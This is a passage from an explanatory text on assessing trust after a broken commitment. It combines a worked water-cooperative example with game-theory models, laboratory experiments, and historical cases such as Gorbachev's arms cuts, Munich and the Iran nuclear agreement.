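| 0.67 | 2.0 | 40% |
| 0.56 | 3.2 | 25% |
| 0.33 | 8.0 | 10% |

A board with an estimate of 0.75 could persuade the cooperative even with a gesture that more than half of all cheats would copy. At 0.33, the estimate based on the single dry summer, it would need a gesture that hardly any cheat would make. That gesture will usually have to demand a greater sacrifice, but one that an honest board can still make.

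### Large enough to deter, small enough to risk

A gesture can also be too risky for an honest party that distrusts the other side. Kydd (2000) examined this problem between states that might each be willing to cooperate but fear the other would exploit them. His central result is that they can reassure each other if trustworthy parties are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

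*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) presents a version of Kydd's model with two players and two rounds. In each round, the players simultaneously decide whether to cooperate. Each knows its own type but not the other's. Their second-round payoffs are as follows.

| Player | Both cooperate | Only the other cooperates | Only this player cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
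| Trustworthy | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Untrustworthy | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Kydd defines trust as the probability, *t*, that the other player is trustworthy. If there were only one round, a trustworthy player would gain 1 by cooperating with a trustworthy partner and lose 1 by cooperating with an untrustworthy one, so its trust threshold would be 0.5.

The extra round lets players with less trust than this reassure each other. The first-round payoffs are the same numbers multiplied by *α*, which measures how much is at stake in that round. Suppose trustworthy players cooperate in the first round and untrustworthy ones don't, and trustworthy players cooperate in the second round only if their partner cooperated in the first.

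An untrustworthy player could pretend to be trustworthy by cooperating in the first round. This lowers its payoff by *α*, whatever its partner does. With probability *t*, its partner is trustworthy and will cooperate in the second round, which lets the untrustworthy player take 2. Pretending is therefore not worthwhile if *α* is greater than 2*t*.

A trustworthy player gains *α* by cooperating first if its partner is trustworthy, and loses *α* if not. It also gets a second round worth 2 with probability *t*. It takes the risk if

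*tα* − (1 − *t*)*α* + 2*t* > 0,

which, when *t* is below 0.5, means that *α* must be less than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

If *t* is one third, the opening stakes must be between 0.67 and 2 times those of the second round. Untrustworthy players sometimes cooperate at smaller stakes to set up a later betrayal, while even trustworthy players won't risk cooperating at larger ones. Kydd concluded that a suitable range always exists, however little the players initially trust each other. But the range shrinks quickly as *t* falls. If *t* is 0.1, it runs only from 0.20 to 0.25, so two trustworthy players who misjudge the stakes slightly would miss it.

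Scholars known as offensive realists doubt that such gestures often work in practice. They argue that when states feel insecure, a convincing gesture is too dangerous even for trustworthy states, and when states feel safe, hostile ones will make it too. Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory with 321 participants, mostly undergraduates, who played for small amounts of money. The researchers randomly assigned each player a type and told everyone the probability that their partner was trustworthy.

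The mechanism worked broadly as Kydd had described. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative gestures when the first-round stakes were lowest and nearly 85 percent when they were highest. If half of all players were trustworthy, the likelihood ratio was about 1.5 at the lowest stakes and between 5 and 6 at the highest. Players also became more confident in a partner who had cooperated at higher stakes. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

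### Gorbachev's gestures

Kydd applied his theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who tried in the late 1980s to convince the West that the Soviet Union was no longer a threat. His gestures differed in how much a hostile Soviet government would have lost by making them.

In July 1985, four months after taking office, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August, and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, dismissing the offer as propaganda and pointing out that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests. A hostile government could have made the same announcement, gained the good publicity and resumed testing whenever it liked. The Soviet Union gave up more as Gorbachev extended the pause, and it did not test again until February 1987, although the United States kept testing. Even so, the pause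 changed few minds in Washington.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 had more effect. It required both countries to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846. It also let American inspectors onto Soviet missile sites. In Moscow in May 1988, President Reagan said that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era. But Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger had warned during the negotiations that removing the missiles could leave Western Europe more exposed to the Soviet army. If they were right, even a hostile Soviet government had reason to sign, so the treaty proved less about Soviet intentions than the number of missiles suggests.

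Gorbachev answered that worry at the United Nations in December 1988. He announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, without asking for anything in return. As Yoder and Haynes explain, giving up the means to attack is a much heavier loss for a state that wants to expand than for one that doesn't. A Soviet invasion of Western Europe would have needed these forces, so the cuts met Spence's condition much better than the pause in testing did.

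The speech impressed many people in the West, but the incoming Bush administration remained cautious. In January 1989 its national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, suggested publicly that Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble within the Western alliance, and the administration spent months reviewing its policy. Waiting was defensible because no tanks had moved by the day of the speech, and Gorbachev had promised what Quek calls installment costs, which he could still avoid. The administration's doubts eased during 1989, as the withdrawals went ahead and the Soviet army stayed in its barracks while communist governments fell across eastern Europe.

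The order of events fits the theory, since the gestures that would have harmed a hostile government most had the most effect. But each gesture also followed earlier ones, when Western trust was already higher. In November 1988, before Gorbachev announced the troop cuts in his December speech, British prime minister Margaret Thatcher said the Cold War was over. By then the Soviet Union was leaving Afghanistan and had released many political prisoners. Gorbachev had domestic reasons for these changes, so they may have worked partly as indices. Nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the December speech from the effects of these earlier changes.

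### When observers doubt the signal

Models of costly signals usually assume that the observer knows how costly a signal is for each type of sender. In practice, observers have to estimate this, and what they already believe may influence their estimates. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021) argues that whether policymakers believe an adversary's signals often determines the prospects for cooperation.

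Disagreement about a gesture doesn't by itself show bias. If one member of the cooperative starts at 0.56 and another at 0.2, and both give the wells a likelihood ratio of 4, they end at 0.83 and 0.5. They have learned the same amount but should still plant different crops. The second member is biased if she lowers the ratio because she already dislikes the board, for example by assuming that the wells must be a trick.

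The two can be hard to tell apart. Some Western sceptics argued that Gorbachev was cutting his army because the Soviet economy could no longer support it. If so, a hostile leader might have made the same cuts to gain time, which made them weaker evidence of good intentions. This was a reasonable argument about the likelihood ratio, but it was also an easy one to make for anyone who had already decided that Gorbachev was hostile.

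The laboratory results suggest that low trust reduces cooperation more than Kydd's model implies. When Yoder and Haynes told players that only a third of partners were trustworthy, pairs who were both trustworthy failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Under the model, they should have been able to identify each other and cooperate fully at some of those stakes. Trustworthy players were also less willing to make the opening gesture when trust was low, which left many convincing signals unsent.

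This is evidence that distrust blocks reassurance, but it doesn't prove that the players misread the signals. Some may have been cautious because they correctly expected others to be cautious. The players also had no history with one another, and their distrust came from a probability shown on a screen. A party that has suffered a real breach might be harder to convince.

An earlier experiment that Quek describes gives more direct evidence about observers. Players given a strong reason to stand firm were more likely to pay for a costly signal, so the signal was informative. Yet players who received it were no more likely to give way than those who received none. Two later survey experiments, however, found that sunk costs and tied hands made threats more credible. Together with Quek's own results, they suggest that observers do respond to cost, at least when it is large and clearly described.

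The board may therefore have to do more than the calculation shows is necessary. If the cooperative's members treat the wells as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 4, their estimate rises only to 0.71, and they will plant barley even though the board has given them good enough reason to plant rice.

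## Errors in judging a party that has broken its word

An assessor can undervalue a convincing gesture, as in the example of the wells, or believe a pledge on poor evidence. Psychologists and historians have described several such errors, and an assessor can check its own reasoning for most of them.

### When bad news should outweigh good

The psychologist Paul Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, had college students rate 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant near their homes. Bad news, such as officials covering up a safety problem, lowered their trust far more than good news, such as a year without safety problems, raised it. Slovic concluded that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same asymmetry in a survey of 396 people in Britain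 about genetically modified food.

A broken promise can justifiably lower trust more than a kept promise raises it. Suppose the cooperative thinks the board is equally likely to be reliable or an opportunist. A reliable board keeps an ordinary promise 95 percent of the time and an opportunist 75 percent. A kept promise then raises the probability that the board is reliable from 0.50 to 0.56, while a breach lowers it to 0.17. The breach moves the estimate almost six times as far, but kept promises are almost six times as common, so the expected change is zero. The expected change is zero for any estimate updated by Bayes' rule, because if the cooperative could predict that the evidence would on average lower its estimate, it should lower the estimate now.

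Slovic's students may have answered reasonably, because they were often comparing a scandal with an uneventful year, and even a badly run plant has many uneventful years.

Giving a breach more weight than good conduct is a mistake when the two are equally informative. Suppose that in a severe drought a reliable board releases the water 75 percent of the time and an opportunist 25 percent. If a member's estimate that the board is reliable starts at 0.5, it should rise to 0.75 after a release or fall to 0.25 after a breach. A member who would drop to 0.25 but rise only to 0.55 undervalues the release. It is also a mistake to stop counting good conduct. At the rates for ordinary promises, seven kept promises outweigh one breach, so a member who is as suspicious after twenty kept promises as just after the breach has made an error.

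Existing distrust may be part of the cause. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys in which both the kind of news and people's initial trust in the nuclear or food industry mattered. To guard against this, the cooperative can estimate how often an opportunist would have behaved as well as the board just did, and use that estimate to decide how much the good conduct counts.

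### When no conduct can count in the counterpart's favour

John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, deeply distrusted the Soviet Union. The political scientist Ole Holsti analysed his public statements in *The belief system and national images* (1962) and found that when Dulles thought the Soviets were becoming less hostile, he also tended to think they were weaker or failing, and his overall opinion of them stayed negative. Dulles attributed their 1955 agreement to leave Austria to the failure of their policies in Europe. When they announced in 1956 that they would cut their forces by 1.2 million men, he pointed to economic need and suggested the men might go to work on more dangerous weapons.

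*The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* traces this pattern to people's habit of crediting good outcomes to their own efforts and blaming bad ones on factors beyond their control. Someone who credits a Soviet concession to American pressure can't also take it as evidence that Soviet intentions have changed. Mercer's theory predicts much the same, because it holds that people explain an adversary's welcome conduct by the adversary's circumstances.

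Any one of these readings could be right, but it is an error to treat a concession and its absence as evidence for the same conclusion. Suppose a member of the cooperative thinks that 60 percent of boards that would break the pledge would offer a gift first, compared with 40 percent of those that would keep it. If the board offers a gift, the likelihood ratio in favor of it keeping the pledge is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, which should make her more suspicious. If it offers none, the ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which should reassure her. No probabilities can justify becoming more suspicious in both cases.

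In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Robert Jervis argued that fitting new information to existing beliefs isn't necessarily irrational. Nobody can interpret facts without some theory, and a scientist who abandoned a well-supported theory at every odd result would make no progress. Someone with good reason to think a government is aggressive is right to be suspicious of its proposals. But Jervis thought decision makers more often hold on to their views too long than change them too readily. He cites an experiment in which people who were briefly shown playing cards with the suit colours reversed needed more time to recognise them than normal cards, and sometimes mistook them for normal ones.

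Dulles may also have been more flexible than his statements suggest. Jervis notes that leaders may express fewer doubts than they have, because effective leadership requires it. Ullrich, in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, finds that Dulles and President Eisenhower revised their perceptions of the Soviet Union in 1956, though only after three years of change following Stalin's death. On that account, Dulles gave the evidence too little weight for years but eventually responded to it.

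An assessor can check for this error by asking what a sincere counterpart would do that an insincere one would not. If the assessor can't think of anything, its judgment is no longer based on evidence. Gorbachev's troop cuts in the 1980s may be an example of such an action, because they would have harmed a Soviet government planning an attack.

### Watching what is vivid or easy to count

Assessors can also go wrong by relying on the wrong evidence. Yarhi-Milo's book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) examines how British officials judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. She found that leaders relied heavily on personal impressions from meetings and on actions that seemed vivid or fit their existing beliefs, while intelligence services concentrated on military capabilities, which they had the staff and methods to measure.

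Meetings can reveal how a leader thinks, and an army is harder to fake than a speech. But a vivid impression isn't necessarily reliable, and a large army may be for defence. Yarhi-Milo's cases show which indicators people used, but they don't establish which ones predict best.

In the river case, dinner with the board's new chair might impress the cooperative's chair, while the cooperative's engineer counts the pumps in the upper valley. Eiser and White (2005), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, summarise research suggesting that people trust others more when they see them as knowledgeable, honest and similar to themselves. The two chairs may get on well because they both grew up on rice farms, but that is weak evidence of what the board will do in August. The pump count is better evidence of how tempted the board will be to break its word again, unless the pumps are there to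 drain fields after floods.

When two parts of an organisation reach different conclusions about a counterpart, they may be watching different indicators. They can compare their evidence by giving each indicator a likelihood ratio. A pleasant dinner, for example, would have a ratio close to 1, because it is about as likely whether or not the counterpart intends to keep its word.

### Believing a pledge because one needs it

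By September 1938, Adolf Hitler had sent troops into the Rhineland in breach of the Locarno Treaty and annexed Austria, whose independence he had agreed to respect in 1936. He now demanded the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, and said it was his last territorial demand in Europe. After first meeting Hitler, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wrote to his sister that he thought Hitler could be relied on once he had given his word. Britain, France and Italy accepted the German demand at Munich at the end of the month, but German troops occupied Prague in March 1939.

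Chamberlain badly needed Hitler to keep his pledge. His military advisers had warned him that Britain was not ready for war, and many people expected bombing to destroy its cities. He may have believed Hitler because the alternative was so frightening.

Jervis doubted that the evidence for widespread wishful thinking was as good as people assumed. He also pointed out that Winston Churchill, who was right about Hitler, interpreted ambiguous information to fit his own beliefs much as Chamberlain did. Chamberlain's error therefore doesn't prove that his hopes misled him. One can also defend the agreement as a way to gain time to rearm, which did not require believing Hitler.

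That defence depends on keeping the need for an agreement separate from the probability that the other side will honour it. Suppose the price of barley collapses, so that planting it earns the cooperative 2 units less. Rice with river water is now 3 units better than barley instead of 1, and rice without it is only 2 units worse instead of 4. The trust threshold falls from 0.8 to 2/(3 + 2), or 0.4. At the estimate of 0.56 from the board's record, planting rice is worth 0.8 units more than barley on average. The cooperative should accept the agreement, but the board is no more honest, and there is still a 44 percent chance that the water won't come. If a member now says she is sure the board has changed, she has let the price of barley affect her judgement of the board, and she may see no reason to put aside money for a failed harvest.

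A sign of this error is a rise in the estimated probability that the counterpart will keep its new commitment, although the counterpart has done nothing new. One way to correct the error is to ask people who won't have to make the decision to estimate that probability before anyone tells them the consequences of refusing.

### Lies, promises and apologies

After a breach, the counterpart usually tries to influence what the assessor believes about it by apologising, explaining or promising to do better. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) tested how well such words work when the conduct that follows is always the same.

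The 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, each played seven rounds with an unseen partner. In each round, the participant could keep $6 or pass it to the partner. Any money passed tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers had scripted the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one. Before the first two rounds, half the participants received notes falsely promising them $12. Before the third round, some received a promise to return $9 from then on, some an apology, some both and some neither.

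| Effect on the share who passed the money | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 6 | Projected long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier lies | 0 | −15 points | −36 points | −37 points |
| New promise, no earlier lies | +58 points | +35 points | +7 points | 0 |
| Apology, no earlier lies | +6 points | +7 points | +2 points | +2 points |

Among people who received no later promise or apology, projected earnings imply that about 89 percent of those who had not been lied to would eventually pass the money, compared with 52 percent of those who had. The gap grew as the partner continued to behave well, because people who had been lied to responded less to good conduct. None of the apology's effects in the table was statistically significant.

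The study's best-known conclusion is that trust can recover from bad conduct but not fully from bad conduct combined with deception. The deceived group is more relevant to judging pledges, because the partner had made no promise to the other group. In the third round, a new promise had an effect of only about 7 points on people who had been lied to, 51 points less than on people who had not.

It is less certain that trust never recovers, because the long-run figures extend a statistical model beyond a game in which participants saw only a few rounds of good conduct. The deceived players may also have been right to hold back. They gained $3 by passing the money if the partner returned $9 and lost $6 if the partner returned nothing, so the trust threshold, the probability of return at which they would break even on average, was 0.67. An opportunist might well have returned $9 for a few rounds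 to cheat later.

Lying increased a partner's earnings only at first. On average across all the messages that might follow, a partner who lied would have earned $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, against $8.53 for one who did not. Over the next four rounds, the liar would have earned $3.95 a round and the other partner $6.48. By the end of the sixth round, the liar would have been about $3 behind in total.

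Tomlinson (2012), in *The impact of apologies and promises on post‐violation trust*, also separated apologies from promises in a trust game and found that the effect of each depended on whether the other was present. Schweitzer and colleagues found no significant interaction of this kind. They acknowledged that their apology offered no explanation or compensation, so a better one might have worked.

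### Failures of competence and of integrity

A counterpart that apologises admits the breach, which may help or harm it depending on what people think the breach reveals. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed 200 students a filmed interview with an applicant for a job as a tax accountant. The recruiter mentioned a rumour that she had filed an incorrect tax return in her last job. In some versions the rumour was that she had misunderstood the tax rules, a failure of competence, and in others that she had done it deliberately, a failure of integrity. She either apologised and said it would not happen again or denied responsibility. In a second experiment with 444 students, an official investigation then found her guilty or innocent. The table gives the students' average willingness to hire her, out of 7.

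| Accusation and response | No finding | Guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, apology | 4.56 | 4.21 | 5.20 |
| Ignorance, denial | 4.22 | 2.85 | 5.31 |
| Dishonesty, apology | 3.57 | 4.07 | 4.38 |
| Dishonesty, denial | 4.45 | 2.82 | 5.67 |

When there was no official finding, an apology restored more trust after an accusation of ignorance and a denial restored more after an accusation of dishonesty, but neither restored it fully. In a pilot study, average willingness to hire fell from about 5 before the accusation to 3.26 after an accusation of ignorance and 2.00 after one of dishonesty.

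Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to what people think each kind of failure proves. People give more weight to successes when judging competence, because anyone can perform badly on an off day but only a capable person can perform very well. When judging integrity, they give more weight to failures, because they assume that dishonest people often behave honestly but honest people never cheat. Confessing to dishonesty therefore damages trust more than promising to reform can repair it.

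An assessor can err by giving a denial too much weight, since a dishonest party can deny dishonesty as easily as an honest one. Students who learned that the applicant had falsely denied dishonesty rated her integrity no lower than if she had confessed (2.72 against 2.63). Kim and colleagues worry that this rewards lying. Their hiring figures are less troubling, since the lie reduced willingness to hire from 4.07 to 2.82. Lying about an honest mistake reduced the integrity rating from 4.60 to 2.62, about as low as if she had cheated.

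People can also be too lenient about incompetence. The cooperative needs the board's gate to open every summer, and one success shows only that it can open. A gate that jams one summer in three is too unreliable for growing rice, even if the board means well.

A counterpart can often choose how to describe its failure. The tax return was equally wrong in every version of the interview, and only the explanation changed. If the board says the gate jammed, the cooperative should ask for the repair records and send an engineer before deciding which kind of failure it is dealing with.

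The same team extended this work in *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) to include declining to confirm or deny the accusation. In two laboratory studies, silence did poorly for both kinds of failure, because it neither disputed guilt nor offered any prospect of improvement. *An Empirical Examination of Organisational Trust Recovery*, which looks at companies and their customers, suggests that apology and denial were the most effective of six responses.

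### What games for small stakes can show

These experiments isolate causes well. Because every participant saw the same conduct from the partner, Schweitzer and colleagues could conclude that the lie reduced later trust. Outside a laboratory, parties that lie usually differ from honest ones in many other ways.

The size of the effects is a poor guide to how governments or companies will react. A student who misjudges a partner in an experiment loses a few dollars and never deals with that partner again. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which admitting fault restored cooperation better than denial after a short interaction, but denial could work better after a long one. Organisations can also respond in ways individuals can't, such as dismissing staff or setting up an oversight committee. Jervis warned that states are not individuals and that applying psychological findings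 to organisations requires great care.

Trust probably recovered more easily in the trust game than it would elsewhere, because participants who kept their money still learned what their partner would have returned. An assessor that refuses an agreement doesn't learn whether the counterpart would have honored it, so its distrust may last much longer.

The experiments also measured whether people trusted a counterpart, but they couldn't test whether that trust was justified, because the researchers wrote the partner's decisions in advance and the job applicant was an actor. An assessor can use the results to learn which influences to watch for in its own judgement, but not to estimate the likelihood ratio of a real apology.

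### Naming the evidence in advance

Jervis advised decision makers to work out in advance what evidence would count for and against their beliefs. In the river example, the cooperative could list a few things it expects to learn before planting and estimate how probable each is if the board would keep the pledge and if it would break it. Starting from 0.56, the cooperative could then calculate how its estimate would change in either case.

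| Possible event | Probability if the board would keep the pledge | Probability if it would break it | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board makes a promised spring release in dry weather | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Upper-valley farmers plant more maize | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| The board sends a friendly letter | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

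In every row, the last two figures should lie on opposite sides of 0.56 or both equal it. A member who thinks both outcomes would lower her estimate is reasoning as Dulles did in Holsti's account, while one who thinks both would raise it probably wants the agreement too much.

The cooperative should date the list and keep it. If the spring release arrives on time and a member then argues that the release proves nothing, she should have to say what new information has changed the probabilities since she wrote the list.

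## Choosing terms that require less trust

The cooperative has so far looked for evidence that would raise its estimate from 0.56 to the trust threshold of 0.8. It can also ask for terms that lower the threshold.

### What an inspector is worth

Suppose the board lets the cooperative post an inspector at the dam in May. The board must be setting water aside by May to release the promised amount in August. If the inspector reports that it isn't, the farmers can switch to barley and withhold their payment, losing only 0.25 units on rice seedlings. She catches a planned breach 80 percent of the time. If she misses it, the cooperative loses 4 units as before.

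The average loss from a breach is now 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1 unit instead of 4, so the threshold falls from 0.8 to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The cooperative's estimate of the board is still 0.56, but that is now high enough without wells or any other costly signal.

| Share of breaches the inspector catches | Average loss from a breach | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 2.13 | 0.68 |
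| 80% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.44 | 0.30 |

Rice is now worth only 0.11 units more than barley on average, so the inspector must cost less than that. She must also catch at least 73 percent of breaches, and do so early. If she reported in July, when changing crops would lose the farmers 2 units, the threshold would be 0.71. False alarms alone, in a fifth of the summers when the board was complying, would raise the threshold to 0.57, just above the estimate, because the farmers would throw away good seedlings and lose a good season.

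Inspection may also make the board more likely to keep its word. In the earlier examples, the board gained 0.5 by keeping its word for a summer and 1 by breaking it. If getting caught leaves the board no better off than having no agreement, cheating gains it only 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 on average. Even an opportunist would then do better to release the water, so an estimate of how likely the board is to release it is probably too low if it is based on summers without an inspector.

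A board that wants to cheat will also look for ways to evade her inspections. It might set the water aside in May, as she expects, and then pump it out below the gate in August. The 80 percent therefore has to apply to breaches the board is trying to hide. She can also inspect the dam only while the board lets her in.

### Deposits and escrow

The board could instead leave a deposit with a bank, which would pay it to the cooperative if the water didn't arrive. A deposit of 2.75 units would reduce the cooperative's loss to 1.25 and the threshold to 0.56. A much smaller deposit might be enough to keep the board honest, because the board gains only 0.5 more by breaking its word than by keeping it. But if a severe drought made the water worth more than the deposit, the board would give up the deposit and the farmers would bear most of the loss.

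The bank could also hold the cooperative's payment in escrow until September. This protects the payment but not the crop, which is the larger part of what the farmers risk.

Either arrangement needs someone to decide whether the board kept its word, which is difficult when a low river has several possible causes. A deposit also tempts the cooperative to claim a breach when a landslide has lowered the river. Schelling's kidnapped prisoner had the same problem, since the kidnapper could use the damaging confession even if the prisoner stayed silent. The board might prefer a deposit that goes to a third party after a breach. That would remove the cooperative's reason to make false claims but leave the farmers without compensation.

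### Starting small

The farmers could plant a little rice this year and more later if the water arrives. The economist Joel Watson analysed such relationships in articles from 1999 and 2002. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) extended the analysis to counterparts with many different degrees of temptation. In each period of its model, one player chooses how much is at stake, and the other then cooperates or betrays. Both players' payoffs grow in proportion to the stakes, and a betrayal ends the relationship. The first player doesn't know how much the second would gain by betraying. The second player is a "bad" type if it would gain more by betraying at full stakes than by cooperating at full stakes forever.

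On the river, the stakes are the share of land planted with rice. If all of it is planted, cooperating again earns the board 0.5 a year, or 5 in total at the same discount as before. A board that could sell the withheld water for 6 is therefore a bad type and will cheat sooner or later.

Suppose the farmers plant rice on a tenth of their land this year and plan to plant all of it next year. Cheating now would earn the board 0.6. If it waits until next year to cheat, it earns 0.05 this year and 6 next year, which together are worth 5.45 today. Like the opportunist on probation, the board behaves well for now because it can gain more later. It releases the water, and the farmers learn nothing about its type.

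This board prefers to wait before cheating whenever the share of land under rice will grow by more than about 2 percent in a year. The farmers would have to expand more slowly than that to make it reveal itself while the stakes are low, and going from a tenth of the land to all of it would then take about 125 years. A board with more to gain by cheating would reveal itself even if the farmers expanded somewhat faster. But if the stakes grow by more than 11 percent a year, every board that discounts the future at the same rate as this one will wait, however much it could gain by cheating.

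Hua and Watson find that starting small can make cooperation possible no matter how likely the counterpart is to be untrustworthy, because early betrayals do little damage. The drawback is that honest parties also give up most of the benefits at first. The assessor also needs a schedule it won't want to change halfway through. After several good summers, the farmers will want to plant all their land at once, and a board that expects this has a reason to wait until then to betray them.

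As in Kydd's model, a first stage can be too small to expose a cheat. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), in *Starting Small*, studied a game in which two anonymous players meet for two rounds. In each round, a player either keeps some tokens or gives the partner three times as many. The total stake is fixed and is split between the two rounds. In an earlier experiment, where a computer set the split at random, pairs earned most with about a third of the stakes in the first round. Moving stakes to the second round makes it safer to cooperate in the first, but beyond some point too many cheats also cooperate in the first round.

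When Andreoni and colleagues let players propose the division themselves, the players moved towards roughly the same split. They also earned more with it than players who had it imposed by the computer, perhaps because proposing a sensible split signals that someone means to cooperate. The best division depends on how many people would cheat and how much they would gain, so a third is not a rule for other settings. These players also had no past breach to overcome.

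### Spreading reliance

Planting rice on half the land halves both the gain and the loss, so it leaves the threshold at 0.8. It helps only if losing the whole crop would do more than twice as much harm as losing half, for example by bankrupting the members.

A second supplier can do more. Suppose a board on another river could also provide enough water and is also 56 percent likely to keep its word. If the two boards' decisions are independent, the chance that at least one delivers is 0.80, just above the threshold. That leaves only about 0.01 units to pay the second board. If the same drought would lead both boards to withhold water, the second agreement adds little or nothing.

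Narang and LeVeck compare this to an investor's portfolio, where holding many assets reduces risk only if they don't all fail together. They found that each past violation made a state about 4 percent more likely to enter its next alliance with several partners rather than one. Members' records of violation were also less correlated in these larger alliances than in alliances of two, as the theory predicts.

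Unreliable members tended to bring more military power, which Narang and LeVeck interpret as compensation for the risk. But Leeds found that major powers violate alliances more often, so the same pattern could appear even if nobody demanded compensation. Narang and LeVeck also found that a state held about 5 percent more two-member alliances for each additional violation by its least reliable partner. They warn that the causation could run the other way, because a state with many allies is more likely to have a bad one among them. Extra partners also take effort to coordinate and can draw a state into their wars.

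### How a bad record changes the terms

Governments also write agreements differently when they distrust a partner. Mattes (2012), in *Reputation, Symmetry, and Alliance Design*, studied alliances between two states from 1919 to 2001. She expected states with a history of violations to sign treaties that specify more precisely when the obligations apply, link the alliance to other issues, and set up more joint institutions. Such terms make a breach easier to recognise or more damaging to the state that commits it.

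Mattes expected this mainly between states of about equal power, and her results generally supported that. In an unequal alliance, the stronger state may not need the protection, and the weaker one can't insist on it. The assessors that most need careful terms may therefore be the least able to get them. The cooperative, for example, can insist on an inspector only if the board needs its money.

A lower price also protects the cooperative. If it paid 1.2 units less for the water, it would gain more from a kept pledge and lose less from a broken one, and the threshold would fall to 0.56. But the board would then earn less by keeping the pledge, so it would have more reason to break it.

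Lenders charge riskier borrowers a higher interest rate. Suppose a safe loan pays 3 percent, and a lender expects to recover 60 percent of what it lent if the borrower defaults. To earn the same 3 percent on average, it must charge 5.3 percent to a borrower with a 95 percent chance of repaying, and 10.6 percent to one with an 85 percent chance. Higher interest also makes the loan harder to repay, so beyond some point a lender does better to refuse the loan than to raise the rate.

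In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), the political scientist Michael Tomz examined three centuries of lending to governments. He argued that investors charge unfamiliar borrowers higher interest rates and lower them as the borrowers repay. He also argued that investors think worse of a government that defaults in good times than of one that defaults in a depression. LeVeck and Narang found something similar for alliances.

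In *Sovereign Defaults*, Cruces and Trebesch (2013) measured how much creditors lost in 180 debt restructurings between 1970 and 2010. Governments that had imposed larger losses later paid significantly higher interest relative to safe bonds and waited longer before they could borrow from private lenders again. Earlier studies had obscured this difference by treating all defaults alike, and many economists had concluded that defaulting has little effect on a government's later borrowing costs. Part of the extra interest may reflect a government's current weakness rather than its reputation, since governments in the worst financial condition tend to impose the largest losses.

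### The Iran nuclear agreement

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran and the Western governments each had reason to doubt the other, and the terms protected the Western governments better than they protected Iran.

Iran had a record of concealment. An exile group exposed its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and the United States, Britain and France revealed another, built inside a mountain at Fordow, in 2009. In December 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003.

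Western governments could accept the agreement without believing that Iran had changed. Inspectors continuously monitored Iran's known enrichment sites. By American estimates, limits on its centrifuges and uranium stockpile extended the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Early detection would therefore leave time to respond. The exchange was also staged, with Iran shipping out most of its enriched uranium and disconnecting thousands of centrifuges before the other parties lifted the main nuclear sanctions in January 2016.

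A "snapback" clause made those concessions reversible. Any of the other parties could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning.

The protection was weaker against a secret site, where a dispute over access could last 24 days. Critics also objected that important limits would expire after ten or fifteen years. A patient opportunist could comply until then and take advantage afterward. Supporters answered that without an agreement, Iran would already be months from a bomb.

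For Iran, the main danger was a change of president in Washington. The agreement was a political commitment that the Senate had not approved as a treaty, and in March 2015, 47 Republican senators had publicly warned Iran's leaders that the next president could cancel it. If the United States broke the agreement, Iran's main remedy was to stop complying too. Iran could fairly easily put its centrifuges back into use, since many were in storage under seal, but it could not quickly recover the uranium it had shipped abroad or the reactor core it had filled with concrete.

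President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. Iran called the withdrawal a breach, while the administration maintained that the president was free to end a political commitment. Even if the withdrawal was only a revision of policy, it came after Iran had made its largest concessions.

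Having several partners did not help Iran much. Britain, France and Germany stayed in the agreement, but many European companies left Iran because they feared losing access to American banks and customers. A trading channel that the three governments set up in 2019 completed a single transaction before they closed it in 2023. American sanctions could reach all the partners, so they tended to become unreliable together.

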